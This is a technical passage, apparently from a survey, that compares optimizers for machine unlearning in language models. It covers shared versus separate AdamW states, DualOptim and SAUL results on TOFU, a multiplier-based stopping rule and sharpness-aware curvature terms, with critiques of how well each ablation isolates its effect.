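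The same line would be a quick control for comparing optimizers. One could score several points on the line for each finished model, AdamW and Sophia, and compare the two at equal distances from the original. On the 1-billion-weight model, scoring a point with a single metric took about three seconds, whereas a GradDiff training run took ten minutes. Shrinking the final weight change isn't quite the same as taking shorter steps throughout, because shorter steps would have changed the gradients along the way.

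Two optimizers can both be sensitive to the learning rate and still differ at their best settings, so sensitivity shows that a comparison needs tuning, but not that step size explains a second-order method's advantage. When McKinney and colleagues swept the step size for each of K-FADE's curvature matrices, the matrices still differed at their best settings. The step-size explanation would gain support if a first-order method matched a second-order one after equal tuning. The learning-rate experiments in this section don't include a second-order optimizer, and SOUL's runs gave AdamW and Sophia different retain weights in most comparisons.

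### Why one AdamW state distorts two objectives

AdamW's state consists of an average of the gradients and an average of their squares. In most unlearning runs, forget and retain gradients both go into these same averages.

Suppose that forget and retain steps alternate, and that one weight has a forget gradient of 0.01 and a retain gradient of 0.0001. The shared average of squared gradients is about 0.00005, and its square root is 0.0071. If we ignore momentum, the forget step moves the weight by $1.4\,\eta$ and the retain step by $0.014\,\eta$. If the two gradients were swapped, the retain step would be a hundred times larger than the forget step. With a separate optimizer state for each objective, all of these steps would have length $\eta$.

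Averaging the gradients adds a second distortion, since a retain step then partly follows stored forget gradients, and the reverse.

Separate states change the direction of the combined update as well as its length. In the SOUL example, the weight has averaged gradients of 0.003 on the forget set and 0.002 on the retain set. A capped Sophia step moves it by the full $\eta$ in the direction of whichever objective has the larger weighted gradient. Two AdamW states would produce two steps of about $\eta$ in opposite directions, which cancel. Weights on which the objectives conflict would therefore tend to stay where they are, without a curvature estimate. Separate states use more memory, because AdamW has to store four averages per weight instead of two.

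*DualOptim* (Zhong, Luo and Liu, 2025) proposed this separation. In an image classifier trained with SGD, they found that forget gradients were much longer and more variable than retain gradients. They also derived an upper bound on how much the weights can vary between runs, and proved that it is never higher with separate momentum than with shared momentum. But the theorem compares the two methods at the same learning rate, and shared momentum moves the weights sooner. With a shared momentum of 0.9, after one forget step and one retain step, the first forget gradient has moved the weights 1.9 times as far as it would have with separate momentum. The difference between the bounds comes from this faster movement, which a lower learning rate could also reduce.

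The experiments are more convincing. On CIFAR-10 images, replacing one Adam state with two cut the average gap to the retrained model from 1.35 to 0.55 percentage points and halved the variation between runs. When Lion's sign steps replaced Adam's steps, the gap with two states was 1.82 points.

The TOFU results are harder to interpret because separate states also allow separate learning rates. For Llama 2, the learning rate for forgetting was $1.45 \times 10^{-6}$ with one of the losses, about a seventh of the rate for retaining. With this loss, the average of forgetting and capability on the 1 percent task rose from 0.824 to 0.852, but some of that gain may come from the smaller forget steps.

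### One state against two at equal forgetting

*SAUL* (Choi, Yang and Park, 2026) reports a more direct test on TOFU, using a Llama 3.2 model with 1 billion weights and the 1 percent forget set. The researchers tuned the methods to reach about the same word overlap with the forget answers. GPT-5.1 then judged whether answers to the other questions were correct. The last column is the harmonic mean of the three percentages before it.

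| Method | Forget overlap | Retain set | World facts | Real authors | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One AdamW state | 0.02 | 50.5% | 70.4% | 35.2% | 48.0 |
| Two AdamW states | 0.02 | 64.3% | 80.0% | 49.0% | 61.9 |
| Two states with a stopping rule | 0.01 | 63.2% | 82.6% | 54.4% | 64.8 |
| SAUL | 0.02 | 68.3% | 79.7% | 71.4% | 72.8 |

Splitting the state raised the harmonic mean by almost 14 points at equal forgetting, far more than the spread of 1 to 2 points over five runs. Neither version uses a curvature matrix, so a first-order optimizer can preserve much more of a model just by averaging its gradients differently. When a second-order optimizer beats ordinary AdamW, the gain may therefore not come from curvature.

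The size of the effect is less certain than the table suggests. The search covered AdamW learning rates from $10^{-5}$ to $5 \times 10^{-5}$, and the two-state version used the lowest of these. The paper doesn't list the setting selected for the single-state version, which might have done better at a rate below $10^{-5}$. On reworded questions, the harmonic mean was 38 with one state, with a spread of 9 points, and 56 with two, with a spread of 16.

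An overlap of 0.02 also means that both versions forgot too much. When asked for the name of an invented author, the two-state model gave a wrong first name and then repeated the word "experience", while the full SAUL model gave a fluent but wrong answer.

SAUL adds a stopping rule to the two states. It minimizes the retain loss while requiring the forget loss $L_f$ to stay above a threshold $\alpha$, and adjusts a multiplier $\lambda$ after each batch:

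$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\; \lambda + \mu(\alpha - L_f)\bigr).$$

Here $\mu$ controls how quickly the multiplier $\lambda$ reacts. When $\lambda$ reaches zero, the forget steps stop. While $\lambda$ is positive, SAUL multiplies the forget gradient by it and passes the result to AdamW, which largely cancels any steady change of scale. The multiplier therefore acts mostly as a switch that limits how many forget steps the model takes.

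Curvature does enter SAUL, through sharpness-aware minimization. For each objective, SAUL shifts the weights a short distance $\rho$ along or against the gradient and computes a new gradient there. For a small shift along the gradient, the result is

$$\nabla L\!\left(\theta + \rho\,\frac{g}{\|g\|}\right) \approx g + \rho\,\frac{Hg}{\|g\|}.$$

The extra term can change the step's direction, which NGDiff's single number cannot do. Removing this component from SAUL lowered the harmonic mean from 72.8 to 66.0. Without the stopping rule, however, including the component lowered it from 61.2 to 57.3. The version without the component also used a threshold of 30 instead of 10, and its listed settings still include a shift for the retain gradient, so the ablation doesn't isolate the contribution of curvature.
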